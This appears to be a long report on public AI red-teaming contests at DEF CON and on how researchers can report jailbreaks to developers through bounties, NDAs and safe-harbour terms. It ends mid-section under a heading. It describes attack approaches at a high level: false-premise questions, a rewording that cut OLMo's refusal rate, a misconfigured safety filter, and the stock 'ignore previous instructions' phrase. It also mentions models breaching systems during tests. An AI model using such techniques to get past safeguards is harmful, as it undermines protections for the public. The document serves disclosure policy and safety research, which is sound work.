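The well-known tricks mostly failed. Participants told a model to ignore its previous instructions 580 times, and it never worked. Prompts that began by assigning the model a role succeeded in 9.8% of 2,413 attempts. People did much better by asking questions that contained a false assumption. When one contestant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it is not, the chatbot gave details of Qatar's ore reserves. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots confirming what their users already believe. That seems sensible, but the choice of challenges favoured the result, since in about half of them contestants had to get the model to say something false.

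It also means many of the successful attacks looked like normal use. A company can't block everyone who asks for a story or gets a fact wrong, and the report acknowledges that attacks are hard to tell from acceptable requests.

The organisers published headline numbers within weeks. They planned to give cleaned data to researchers in September 2023, issue the transparency report in February 2024 and release the full dataset that August. The report came out on 3 April 2024, after the companies and other partners had seen it in advance, and describes the accompanying dataset as "semi-public". The embargo therefore ran about two months longer than planned. It had little to protect, because nobody needed six months' warning of findings such as chatbots' poor arithmetic.

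Developers seem to have gained little that they could use. *Generative Red Team 3*, written later by the organisers at AI Village, says that the 2023 contest "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws" or show how to improve the models, and that vendors had trouble using findings in that format at scale. Anonymity probably didn't help, because readers of the contest report could not tell which vendor to blame, and Bruce Schneier had argued that vendors hurry when publication embarrasses them.

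### The 2024 bounty

In August 2024, AI Village replaced the puzzles with a bug bounty and tested Cattell and Ghosh's flaw disclosure procedure with participants. In its announcement, it asked them for sets of examples that showed a tendency, because a vendor can dismiss any single bad output.

Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that screened for harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people produced 200 flaw reports in two days. The organisers deliberately put lofty claims in OLMo's model card to give participants plenty to disprove. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, acted as the vendor on site. It judged each report on its significance, its evidence and whether the behaviour contradicted the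 card. Volunteers helped participants argue their case, and the software logged every prompt and answer so that nobody could submit only the failures.

The review panel returned most reports at the first stage. DEF CON's hackers were used to showing that a break-in is possible, which takes only one demonstration in ordinary software, so many submitted a single prompt that had produced one harmful answer.

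Half a day in, the organisers changed the payments, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. They raised the reward tenfold, to $500, for a report that justified changing the model card. They also added a $50 reward for a single prompt that broke the card's claims, partly to encourage newcomers. They then rejudged all the existing reports and paid more than 20 of the $50 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Even rare failures turn up if people keep trying, and 200 of them at $50 each would have used up the whole $10,000 prize fund. So at the end of the first day, the organisers barred jailbreaks from the $50 tier. A jailbreak could still earn $500, but only with evidence of a general failure.

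In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Dustin Farley, a security engineer at his first DEF CON, described his experience as a participant. He missed the opening announcements and had to ask the panel what a model card was. His first reports were single jailbreaks. After the rules changed, he wrote 20 different prompts of one type, ran each 25 times and submitted the results. The judges wanted more, so he learned an unfamiliar programming tool with help from staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute. By Sunday he had won two $500 bounties, seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work.

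One of Farley's reports led to a change in the model card. OLMo was supposed to refuse 90% of malicious requests, but a simple change to the wording lowered that to between 66% and 72%, so roughly three times as many malicious requests got an answer. A list of single examples would not have shown how large the effect was. McGregor and colleagues think Farley would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that vendors keep a small reward for single examples, with limits, and reserve larger payments for systematic failures.

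Requiring statistical evidence suits most flaws, but it would be a bad rule for the worst ones. If a model gives someone a usable weapons recipe once in a hundred tries, an attacker can ask a hundred times. A developer should want to hear about that single answer, even though it is weak statistical evidence.

The other prize-winning report needed no jailbreak. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, which its model card could be read as offering, and that some of the advice was wrong or invented. The panel responded by adding a disclaimer to the card. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes responsible users less likely to embarrass themselves as some lawyers did by citing chatbot-invented cases in court papers. That may be true, but the model still gave legal advice. McGregor and colleagues also suggest that developers might do better to list the uses they have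 tested and treat all others as unapproved, instead of claiming that a model does everything and adding exceptions after something goes wrong.

Some of the jailbreaks worked because of a setup error. WildGuard was supposed to trigger a refusal when it detected a harmful request. The organisers had connected it so that it only prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, and OLMo did not always follow them. The panel discovered this while processing the reports. Participants couldn't see the setting, so they couldn't tell whether they had found a weakness in the model or in its setup.

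McGregor and colleagues put the total payout at $7,400. The *Hackers' Almanack*, which DEF CON published for policymakers the following February, gives $7,850, shared among 48 people. The extra $450 may be late payments, but that is a guess. By either figure, Farley's $2,350 was about 30% of the money, and about 90% of participants earned nothing.

Publication was much faster than in 2023. AI Village had promised to release every report, appeal and model response immediately after the event, and its *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset* contains the requests that participants sent to OLMo. Immediate release was reasonable for a fairly small research model whose makers believe in openness, but it meant publishing jailbreaks before the next version of the model was ready. McGregor and colleagues expected later versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit, but conceded that such disclosure can guide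 attackers. They left open what vendors should publish and when.

### The exercise that may not have happened

By 2025 the organisers had begun to doubt the evaluations behind the model cards. An evaluation is a set of inputs for a model plus code that checks the outputs. The 2024 organisers had assumed that the evaluations behind OLMo's card were sound, but then found that faulty ones could give false assurance about a model's behaviour. A hacker who checks a model against its card may therefore be relying on inaccurate results.

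AI Village announced its next exercise with the words "AI red teaming is broken" and invited people to DEF CON in August 2025 to attack the evaluations themselves. It planned to bring several models, each built for a different task and with its own model card, and to offer bounties to anyone who showed that an evaluation was incomplete or wrong.

It is unclear whether the exercise ever took place. In 2026 the AI Village's programme page still carried a notice that it would run online "in about a month", and gave no results. Bozdemir's *DEF CON 33*, written for HackerOne, covered two of the village's 2025 talks, along with others from around the convention, but did not mention the exercise. The village evidently still drew a crowd that year. DarkOwl's *DefCon 33* (2025) described people waiting up to two hours to get in, with deepfakes among the attractions.

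The village's programme for DEF CON 34, in August 2026, had two contests but no Generative Red Team. In HalCTF, contestants built autonomous agents (AI systems that take actions with software tools) to attack sandboxed targets that the contestants never accessed directly. The organisers ran all the models centrally so that nobody could win by buying more computing power. In the other contest, novices built tools to help models play Pokémon. A demonstration of live deepfakes ran all weekend.

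AI Village also accepted 34 research posters, most of them about agents. Several dealt with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent processes, such as a phone call, a Slack message or a product description. These problems are closer to traditional vulnerabilities than most of the 2023 challenges were. A company can reduce an agent's permissions and then check that the attack no longer works, which is much easier than checking that a chatbot has stopped agreeing with people.

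In 2023, AI Village gave visitors models to test. Three years later, its keynote panel was about whether to release dangerous capabilities at all. According to AI Village's *Navigating the future of Dual-Use AI at DEFCON 34* (2026), Heather Adkins of Google, Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Schneier were to discuss models that help both defenders and attackers, including how developers evaluate them before release.

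### The organisers' complaint about red teaming

The February 2025 *Hackers' Almanack* titled its chapter on this testing "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". The argument came from Cattell, who had run two of the largest such exercises. In a 2024 talk listed by tl;dr sec, he had already called his own 2023 event "misnamed", because much of what people call red teaming involves no adversary. Researchers from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, left the 2024 convention with a similar impression, that the term had mostly come to mean typing prompts into a language model.

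Cattell's main objection is that the documentation for most models is too fragmented to establish what they are supposed to do. Red teaming is a search for problems that nobody has thought of yet, and testers can't recognise one without knowing the model's purpose. Evaluations don't fill the gap, because even the largest companies cannot afford to build and maintain tests for every use of a general-purpose model. Testers therefore produce many impressive hacks and the developer fixes some of them, but nobody can say whether the system has become secure.

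Cattell's remedy is a permanent programme of coordinated flaw disclosure, with better model cards, bounties for outsiders and a way for them to challenge the evaluations. He wants each break to be "expensive and short lived", and does not expect any of this to make a model unbreakable. He compares the arrangement to American rules for critical medical devices, which are vague about testing before release but detailed about how manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities reported afterwards.

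Cattell is promoting his own proposal, but the 2024 results support his argument. The report about legal advice was possible only because the model card was vague, and the panel could resolve it only by deciding what OLMo was for. Still, his conclusion is too strong. *Rapid Response* showed that a developer can sometimes use one successful jailbreak to block many others of the same kind, so a collection of hacks can be useful even without a good model card.

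The objection is also weakest for catastrophic misuse, because testers don't need a model card to know that a chatbot should not help someone make a pathogen. They have trouble with other questions, such as whether the chatbot's answer is correct and whether it gives an attacker anything new.

The following year's almanack was at least as critical. In announcing it, the University of Chicago (2026) called global standards for AI red teaming "largely performative" and said that non-governmental standards bodies should step in because the industry had not.

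### What a crowd contributes

The best evidence that these events are worthwhile is their effect on participants. Cattell had noticed that few people understood both machine learning and security, and that the existing contests put off beginners. Within a weekend, Farley went from asking what a model card was to changing one. The 2023 organisers brought in 220 students from 18 states, many from groups that rarely take part in the early stages of a technology. These stories are encouraging, but they don't show how many people kept doing this work afterwards.

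Chowdhury argued that public exercises also collect a wider range of views than a professional red team does. At a rehearsal at Howard University in July 2023, Cattell could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background, so he decided that final grades needed more than one person. The study *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) likewise presents public participation as a valuable way to teach people how AI systems fail and to bring in the concerns of the communities those systems affect.

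The 2024 crowd was less varied than this suggests. Most of the hackers' reports were about getting past filters, and McGregor and colleagues thought their panel had coped partly because the hackers had such similar experience. Reports on a model with a broader public would need many more kinds of expert.

A crowd can also produce far more attempts than a small team, and attackers adapt, unlike a fixed test. The US standards agency NIST favours red-teaming competitions for this reason. These competitions can also be held online instead of in person at DEF CON. A month-long online contest in 2025 drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, according to Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran it.

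Trust between hackers and companies is harder to build online than in person. Cattell modelled his approach on DEF CON's medical device lab, where hackers had persuaded a nervous industry that they wanted to help. In 2024 some participants were annoyed when the panel rejected their reports, and it helped that they could walk over and argue. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have worked without this contact. They hope that AI developers and outside testers can avoid the decades of hostility that came before coordinated disclosure in software. Google and Anthropic sent speakers in 2026, which is some sign of progress. However, the 2024 exercise tested one open model from a research institute, whereas eight developers had lent models in 2023.

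### What nobody tested

None of the 21 challenges in 2023 was about biology or chemistry, although DEF CON has a village for biohackers. In the challenge closest to hacking, the model played a system administrator and the participant tried to talk it into granting extra access. Another challenge asked participants to get bad security advice from the model. In 2024 the example categories were harmful language, malicious use, misinformation and privacy. Some reports covered cybercrime, but they measured how often OLMo answered, not whether the answers would have helped a criminal.

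The organisers had good reasons for these limits. They wanted challenges that suited the many teenagers at DEF CON, and they needed the convention's permission even for prompts that might produce hate speech. In 2023 they also had a therapist on call, though nobody asked to see one. The models of the time were also less worrying. Cem Anil of Anthropic told ITPro Today's columnist in 2024 that language models were "not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm", but said this might change.

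What AI models can do has changed most visibly in hacking. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) yet built by the UK's AI Security Institute. A public event where people try to trick a chatbot would not have measured that ability.

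A biological uplift trial would be even harder to run in a convention hall. It needs a comparison group working without the model, and both groups need enough time to attempt something difficult. The 2023 format gave visitors fifty minutes with a chatbot and had no comparison group. If a thousand visitors failed to get anything dangerous, that would be weak evidence about what a trained biologist could do in a month.

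Experts also have to judge the answers. The 2024 panel had to look up whether a chemical formula represented a dangerous or illegal substance. McGregor and colleagues advise developers who can't judge reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting it. This is practical advice for a company, but prohibiting a use doesn't show how dangerous the underlying model is. Finding that out may require testing a version with weaker safeguards, which no developer should give to 2,500 strangers.

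Publishing every prompt and answer online, as the 2024 exercise did, would be reckless if the answers were accurate instructions for making a pathogen. Keeping the records secret would also be difficult. DEF CON's network is known to be hostile, and people who join the wrong Wi-Fi may see their login details on a public display. During the 2023 contest, a hurried repair to the login system put participants' email addresses and passwords into the organisers' security logs. The organisers promptly deleted the passwords, but even a brief mistake of that kind would be unacceptable in a biological trial.

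Hacking ability is easier to test in public because the target can be a harmless copy of a real system. At DEF CON in 2025, Keane Lucas of Anthropic described entering the company's model Claude in seven hacking and cyber defence competitions. Claude placed in the top 3% of one aimed at less experienced players but failed to score in elite contests, including DEF CON's own qualifier. These results measure what a model can do by itself. To measure cyber uplift, the organisers would still have to compare people working with and without the model.

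Public events might test some safeguards against catastrophic misuse by using harmless substitutes. In 2023, participants tried to extract a hidden credit card number, attacking a real protection around a worthless secret. An organiser could tell a model to withhold a harmless fact about chemistry and pay people to extract it. This would give a rough idea of how well the model keeps to a restriction when people try to get around it, but it would not test a classifier that a developer had trained to recognise requests about weapons.

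## Reporting a finding to a developer

At DEF CON in 2024, people who found a problem with OLMo could take it to a review panel in the same room and argue about the verdict. Most people who find a jailbreak have nothing like that. Suppose a researcher with no contacts at the AI companies finds a jailbreak that gets several hosted models to give detailed help with biological weapons. Posting it online would give attackers a jailbreak that still works. The researcher could tell the developers, but some have no proper procedure for receiving such a report, and the two that pay for reports demand secrecy.

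### Where a jailbreak report can go

Barton-Cooper and Gleave concluded in August 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. These were the main options at five companies in 2026.

| Route | What is in scope | Who may use it | Top payment | Confidentiality | Telling other affected developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks that bring out detailed information about biological threats | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix | Only with Anthropic's consent |
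| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | Nothing | No agreement to sign, but the finder coordinates the date of publication with Anthropic | Yes |
| Anthropic's email address for model safety | Other jailbreaks | Anyone | Nothing | No terms specific to jailbreaks | No terms specific to jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set of biosafety questions on GPT-5.6 | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | Unclear |
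| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Mainly misuse of agents; jailbreaks only as a case-by-case exception | Anyone, through the public programme | $7,500 | No terms in the announcement | No terms in the announcement |
| Google's feedback buttons | Any harmful answer | Any user | Nothing | No agreement to sign | No stated restriction |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Jailbreaks and other model safety issues | Anyone | Nothing | No stated terms | No stated terms |
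| Meta | No programme that accepts jailbreaks | – | – | – | – |

Anthropic runs its biological bounty through HackerOne. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted applicants get free access to a protected copy of its latest model and a set of harmful biology questions. They have to find one technique that gets past the filters and produces detailed answers across the whole set. Anthropic grades the answers itself and pays more for those that are more detailed and accurate.

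OpenAI's biological bounty works similarly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for a single prompt to get answers to five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a standing private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

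Both bounties now concentrate on biology. OpenAI's earlier version, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), used ten questions on biology and chemistry. Someone whose jailbreak gets help only with chemical weapons would now struggle to qualify for either company's top reward.

Anthropic is much more open about cyber jailbreaks. After restoring access to Fable 5, it invited security researchers to submit them through HackerOne. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can do so without an NDA. They think Anthropic opened this channel because the government's intervention over Fable 5 had given it a strong reason to show that it could handle reports. That is plausible, but the subject probably matters too, because defenders can often use the details of a cyberattack to protect their systems, while hardly anyone except a model's developer can make defensive use of a method for getting weapons biology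 out of it.

For other jailbreaks, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) welcomes reports by email, although it excludes red teaming from its scope. The rules of Anthropic's public security bounty made the same division in May 2026. So Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate slightly when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has "nowhere to safely disclose" a weapons-related jailbreak. But emailed reports come with few assurances. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of ordinary vulnerabilities within three business days, but it is unclear whether this applies to jailbreaks. Longpre and Appel add in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a bare company email address does not let a finder stay anonymous while following up, or help the company sort its reports.

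Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that Google's feedback buttons have the advantage of capturing the model version and context that engineers need for a diagnosis. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe", but they got no acknowledgement and couldn't track what happened next. They could also fill in a legal complaint form, which carried a warning that Google might take no action. Neither option let them describe the method that produced the answer, which Google would need to know to block other uses of that method.

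Brown and Jaycox gave two further reasons for keeping jailbreaks out of Google's bounty. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates. Jailbreaks also usually affect only the session of the person using them. Duplicates are a real problem, but the point about sessions only makes sense for harms like account theft, where the victim is another user. A jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon endangers people who have never used Google's chatbot. Brown and Jaycox did say Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks.

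xAI, the company now called SpaceXAI, likewise asks for jailbreak reports by email and reserves its bounty for product security. Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty covers a narrow range of safety problems. When OpenAI (2026) launched it in March, it mainly wanted reports of agents leaking users' data or taking harmful actions. If an attacker's text hijacks someone's agent, the attack must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to "user harm" and have a discrete fix. *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists a top reward of $7,500.

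OpenAI used the same reasoning in 2024 when it excluded model safety issues from its listing on the bounty platform Bugcrowd because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". By paying for universal jailbreaks in biology, OpenAI has in effect conceded that it can use reports of particular jailbreaks after all.

A researcher could also apply to join OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers, though this is less useful to someone who has already found something. OpenAI commissions members to test its models, and CyberScoop reported that some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

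### What the companies pay for

AI companies pay far more for the best reports of ordinary security bugs than for any jailbreak. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top payment for such a bug to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That maximum is for exceptional vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software and includes about $72,000 in bonuses for things such as the quality of the report. A more typical critical bug in ChatGPT has a base reward of up to $30,000. A researcher who defeats OpenAI's biological safeguards can earn more than that base reward, but less than a third of the $172,000 maximum.

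Google pays up to $20,000 for an AI bug, according to SecurityWeek, and xAI offered up to the same amount for a critical bug in early 2026. Neither Google nor SpaceXAI pays for jailbreaks, however dangerous the model's answers.

Rewards for jailbreaks have risen where they exist. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an early programme for universal jailbreaks, then $25,000 in a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its maximum is now $35,000. Finders still face a high risk of earning nothing. Under its GPT-5.5 rules, OpenAI guaranteed the full $25,000 only to the first person with a universal jailbreak that cleared all five questions, and it could choose whether to give a smaller award for anything less. An attacker may need help with only one step, so a jailbreak that works on two of the questions could still be worth fixing.

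Companies have published few results from these programmes. The most complete come from a contest that Anthropic held in February 2025, in which people tried to get past new filters meant to block questions about weapons on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions over about a week. The filters evidently stopped most participants, but four teams got through and shared $55,000 for their jailbreaks, some of which were universal or nearly so.

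Google's figures are for AI bugs in general. Brown and Jaycox report that Google received over 140 reports in the first year after it began paying for bugs in generative AI products, and that about one in six led a product team to change something. They say this is similar to the rate across all of Google's bounties. Kotsovinos and Flynn report that Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related issues by October 2025. These figures show that Google can handle a reasonable volume of AI reports, but because jailbreaks were out of scope, they provide no information about its safeguards.

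The current biological bounties are even less informative. The programme pages at Anthropic and OpenAI give the maximum rewards, but not how many universal jailbreaks people have submitted or how long the fixes took. Anthropic's report justifying its safeguards does include a section on red teaming through the bounty and an appendix on an uplift trial that used a recently discovered jailbreak. So a confidential report can lead to useful public evidence, but only if the company chooses to publish it.

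Prize contests run by other organisations are another option. Many people will enter when there is a prize and few barriers, as the turnout for Gray Swan's online contest shows. But the organiser chooses the models, tasks and dates, so someone who already has a jailbreak may find that no current contest covers it.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

A researcher who reports a jailbreak has to admit to probing for harmful output, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out violates the developers' usage policies. The report may also identify the account used, since the company needs details to reproduce the output.

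A researcher could be sued, but losing an account may be the more realistic worry. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A ban would cut a researcher off from the model they study, and perhaps from a tool they use every day. Terms of service can also be broad enough to prohibit the research itself. Longpre and Appel cite clauses against "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", which could cover the repeated trials needed to show how often a jailbreak works.

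Companies' promises mostly cover ordinary security research. Anthropic's disclosure policy contains a safe harbour for people who look for technical vulnerabilities and follow its rules. It excludes adversarial testing of models, so a jailbreaker cannot be sure that the safe harbour applies. Anthropic also decides "in our sole determination" whether someone acted in good faith. If xAI breaks the terms of its own bounty, a participant can recover at most $200.

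People admitted to a biological bounty are in a better position, because the developer has invited them to attack the model and given them a way to do it. They accept secrecy under an NDA in exchange for that permission and a chance of payment.

Two proposals would give everyone else similar permission. In 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre and Appel summarise. The paper proposes that developers commit to taking no legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the company's testing rules. It includes legal language for this commitment, so that each company need not write its own, and a design for "flaw bounties" that would pay for reports of safety problems as well as security bugs.

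The proposal also had a standard report form that records the system, the time, how to reproduce the flaw, which policy it violates and, where possible, the frequency of bad outputs. The form would go to a new coordination centre, an idea since developed in FLARE-AI and other clearinghouse proposals. Longpre and Appel argue that without such arrangements many researchers say nothing or tell only one company when several have the same flaw.

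In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) released a safe harbour statement for AI research that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, to refrain from legal action, and to make limited exceptions to its terms of service. It also agrees to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The statement covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests models from several companies needs a commitment from each one.

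HackerOne advises its customers not to decide by themselves what counts as good faith, and not to withdraw protection after the fact. It also explains that adopting the statement does not change the scope of a bounty. A company could therefore promise not to sue jailbreakers and still refuse to pay them, which would already be an improvement for many researchers.

There is little sign that frontier developers have adopted either proposal. The 34 authors included people from Google and Microsoft, but co-writing a paper does not commit their employers to anything. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but names no company that had adopted the statement. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment. In HackerOne's records from May 2026, an entry for Anthropic's closed disclosure programme shows the platform's older safe harbour, for traditional security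 research, as active and leaves the AI one blank. The entry for its main bounty leaves both blank. The blank fields do not mean that Anthropic refused, and it may have made its choice since, but a researcher could not safely rely on them.

HackerOne turns on its older statement by default for new customers, but an administrator has to switch on the AI statement. Turning on the AI statement by default would be an easy way to spread it. However, OpenAI runs its public safety bounty on Bugcrowd, so a HackerOne setting would not reach every developer.

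### The argument over non-disclosure agreements

The strongest argument for an NDA is that jailbreaks stay dangerous for longer than ordinary bugs, since a jailbreak that one developer has fixed may still work in altered form or on a competitor's model. If an embargo ended with the developer's first fix, attackers might still be able to use the published jailbreak.

Participants also receive sensitive material. Anthropic, for example, gives them its set of harmful biology questions. If the questions leaked, attackers would learn what the company considers dangerous and could practise on the test. A developer is more willing to share such material with people who have agreed to keep it secret. An NDA is also a contract, so it binds people more firmly than software's disclosure norms do. A participant who breaks it could lose their reputation, their account on the platform and possibly a bounty.

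But these agreements cover much more than recipes. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. They may mention the programme and say that they took part, but not which models they tested or how the safeguards work. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". "Findings" seems to include the bare fact that a safeguard failed, and "communications" seems to include messages showing that the company took months to reply.

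A participant who signs an indefinite NDA is never free to disclose a finding without permission. A safeguard could fail repeatedly, and the people who knew about it could not warn the public or, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, a government. Signing also removes the threat of publication, which is the main way to hurry a vendor. Anthropic reserves the right to publish whatever participants submit, but participants need the company's permission to discuss their own work.

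An NDA also binds only those who sign it. Criminals who find the same jailbreak can use, sell or share it while the honest finder stays quiet. Some honest finders will not sign. Online reactions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty were mostly critical, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and one person with relevant interests thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". They also quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, wondering why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". A few online comments are weak evidence about a small specialist community, so it is hard to know how many capable people stay away for this reason.

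The agreements look stricter beside the companies' other policies. Brown and Jaycox wrote of Google's bounties that "we buy bugs, not silence". Finders have to give Google time to fix a bug if they want a reward, but they can publish afterwards. When Anthropic finds vulnerabilities in other people's software, it aims to share the details after 30 days for serious ones and 45 for less serious ones, unless there is a compelling security reason to wait. Weapons-related jailbreaks are a compelling reason to withhold some details, but not to hide everything.

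Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. It would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential permanently, but let the researcher describe the work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable delay. It would also allow reports to governments and other affected developers. This seems right, provided the high-level description leaves out how the jailbreak works, since a skilled attacker could rebuild the jailbreak from a general description of its mechanism. The researcher could instead publish the model's name, the field in which its safeguards failed, and the dates of the report and the fix.

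Even that would tell attackers that a universal jailbreak existed, and some would look for more jailbreaks. The added risk is probably small, since a determined attacker would already expect to find one. Customers and governments would gain much more, because they would have evidence of how often a company's safeguards fail and how quickly it repairs them.

### When the jailbreak works on several models

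The secrecy terms cause a problem for a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models. A jailbreak that defeated both Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological safeguards could in principle earn the researcher $85,000. But the researcher would have to submit it to one company first, and that company's NDA might forbid submitting it to the other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous, though Anthropic's wording seems fairly clear that the researcher would need consent. A cautious researcher would probably stop after the first report.

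This conflicts with Anthropic's own advice about ordinary vulnerabilities. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks people who find a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it to each one separately, and promises never to restrict reports to others. Participants in the cyber jailbreak programme have the same freedom. If that freedom extended to biology, a few more people at other developers would learn of a dangerous jailbreak, but they are the people who can protect the other models.

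Finders with established relationships can already warn several companies privately at once. Irregular, a firm that tests models for developers, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July 2026 that their models had breached systems during its tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular considered this a single issue. The companies disclosed it separately and without coordination, with Google last. But a lone researcher does not have client relationships with four developers and may not know whom to contact.

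Developers could also pass reports to one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other members can share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Until they do, a researcher who reports a finding to one company cannot know whether the others will hear about it.

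### Reports that nobody answers

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI at its safety email address. The report included screenshots of several harmful answers and redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the only reply was an automated one. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI asks people to report safety issues and promises, "We take every report seriously."

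Somebody at xAI may have read the report and acted on it without replying, but an outsider can't tell, which is itself a problem. Having known contacts at a developer does not fully solve the problem. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many frontier developers before release, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies still dispute how serious its findings are and set the timetable for fixes on their own.

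In software, a finder who gets no answer from the vendor can publish the flaw, as under rain forest puppy's policy. But publishing the details of a jailbreak that yields instructions for a chemical weapon would endanger the public far more than it would embarrass the vendor. The threat to publish, on which coordinated disclosure relies, is therefore least credible for the most dangerous findings. Barton-Cooper could still publicise the company's silence without publishing the jailbreak, as he and Gleave did about ten months later, but this puts much less pressure on a company than a working exploit would.

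Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may be one reason developers stay silent. In 2024 legal scholars warned that a developer might avoid documenting the risks of its models because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If someone used a model in an attack, jailbreak reports on file could show that the developer knew its safeguards were weak.

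Developers seem to worry about liability in general. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill, and its spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

None of this shows that xAI, or anyone else, ignored a report because lawyers advised it. An overworked safety team or a badly managed inbox would produce the same silence. Ignoring a detailed report is a poor way to avoid a record, because the sender keeps a copy and an automatic reply shows that it arrived. A plaintiff could then argue that the company was warned and did nothing. Fear of liability better explains more cautious choices, such as not setting up a reporting channel or not investigating how bad a reported jailbreak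 is. Those choices leave the company with fewer documents and less knowledge of its own product.

### Other buyers

A researcher who finds a jailbreak and gets no reply from the developer, or dislikes the terms, could sell it, as some people who find software exploits do. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a lack of legitimate, well-paid channels might encourage people to sell jailbreaks.

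The temptation to sell is probably weaker for most jailbreaks than for software exploits, because nobody needs to pay much for a jailbreak of a weakly defended model. A jailbreak of a hosted model is also a risky purchase. The developer can block it for every user at once and ban the accounts that use it, so the buyer may not have long to recover the cost. Selling is most tempting when a model is both very capable and hard to jailbreak.

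This makes the lack of payment for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 a little odd. Criminals have an obvious commercial use for help with hacking, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Russian cybercriminals already use jailbreaks. Yet Anthropic pays for biology jailbreaks, which probably have fewer paying customers. Anthropic might reply that finders in the cyber programme can instead publish under their own names and build a reputation. People in the biological bounty can earn money but can say little more than that they took part. A programme that offered both money and the right to publish would appeal to more people, although offering payment to anyone would also attract many weak reports, as the $50 prizes did at the 2024 DEF CON exercise.

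Most disappointed researchers will not look for a criminal buyer, but they can publish their findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers already post theirs on X, and cite a researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning of what can happen when a vendor makes legal threats or breaks its commitments. Posting requires no application or NDA and brings immediate credit. It may also get a developer's attention faster than an email, but every attacker who follows the account sees the jailbreak at the same time.

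## Judging how severe a finding is

Someone has to decide how urgent a reported jailbreak is. FAR.AI complained that developers dispute the seriousness of its findings, and until mid-2026 the industry had no agreed method for settling such disputes. Anthropic and several other companies began drafting one after a disagreement about a single jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks.

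### How Fable 5 went offline

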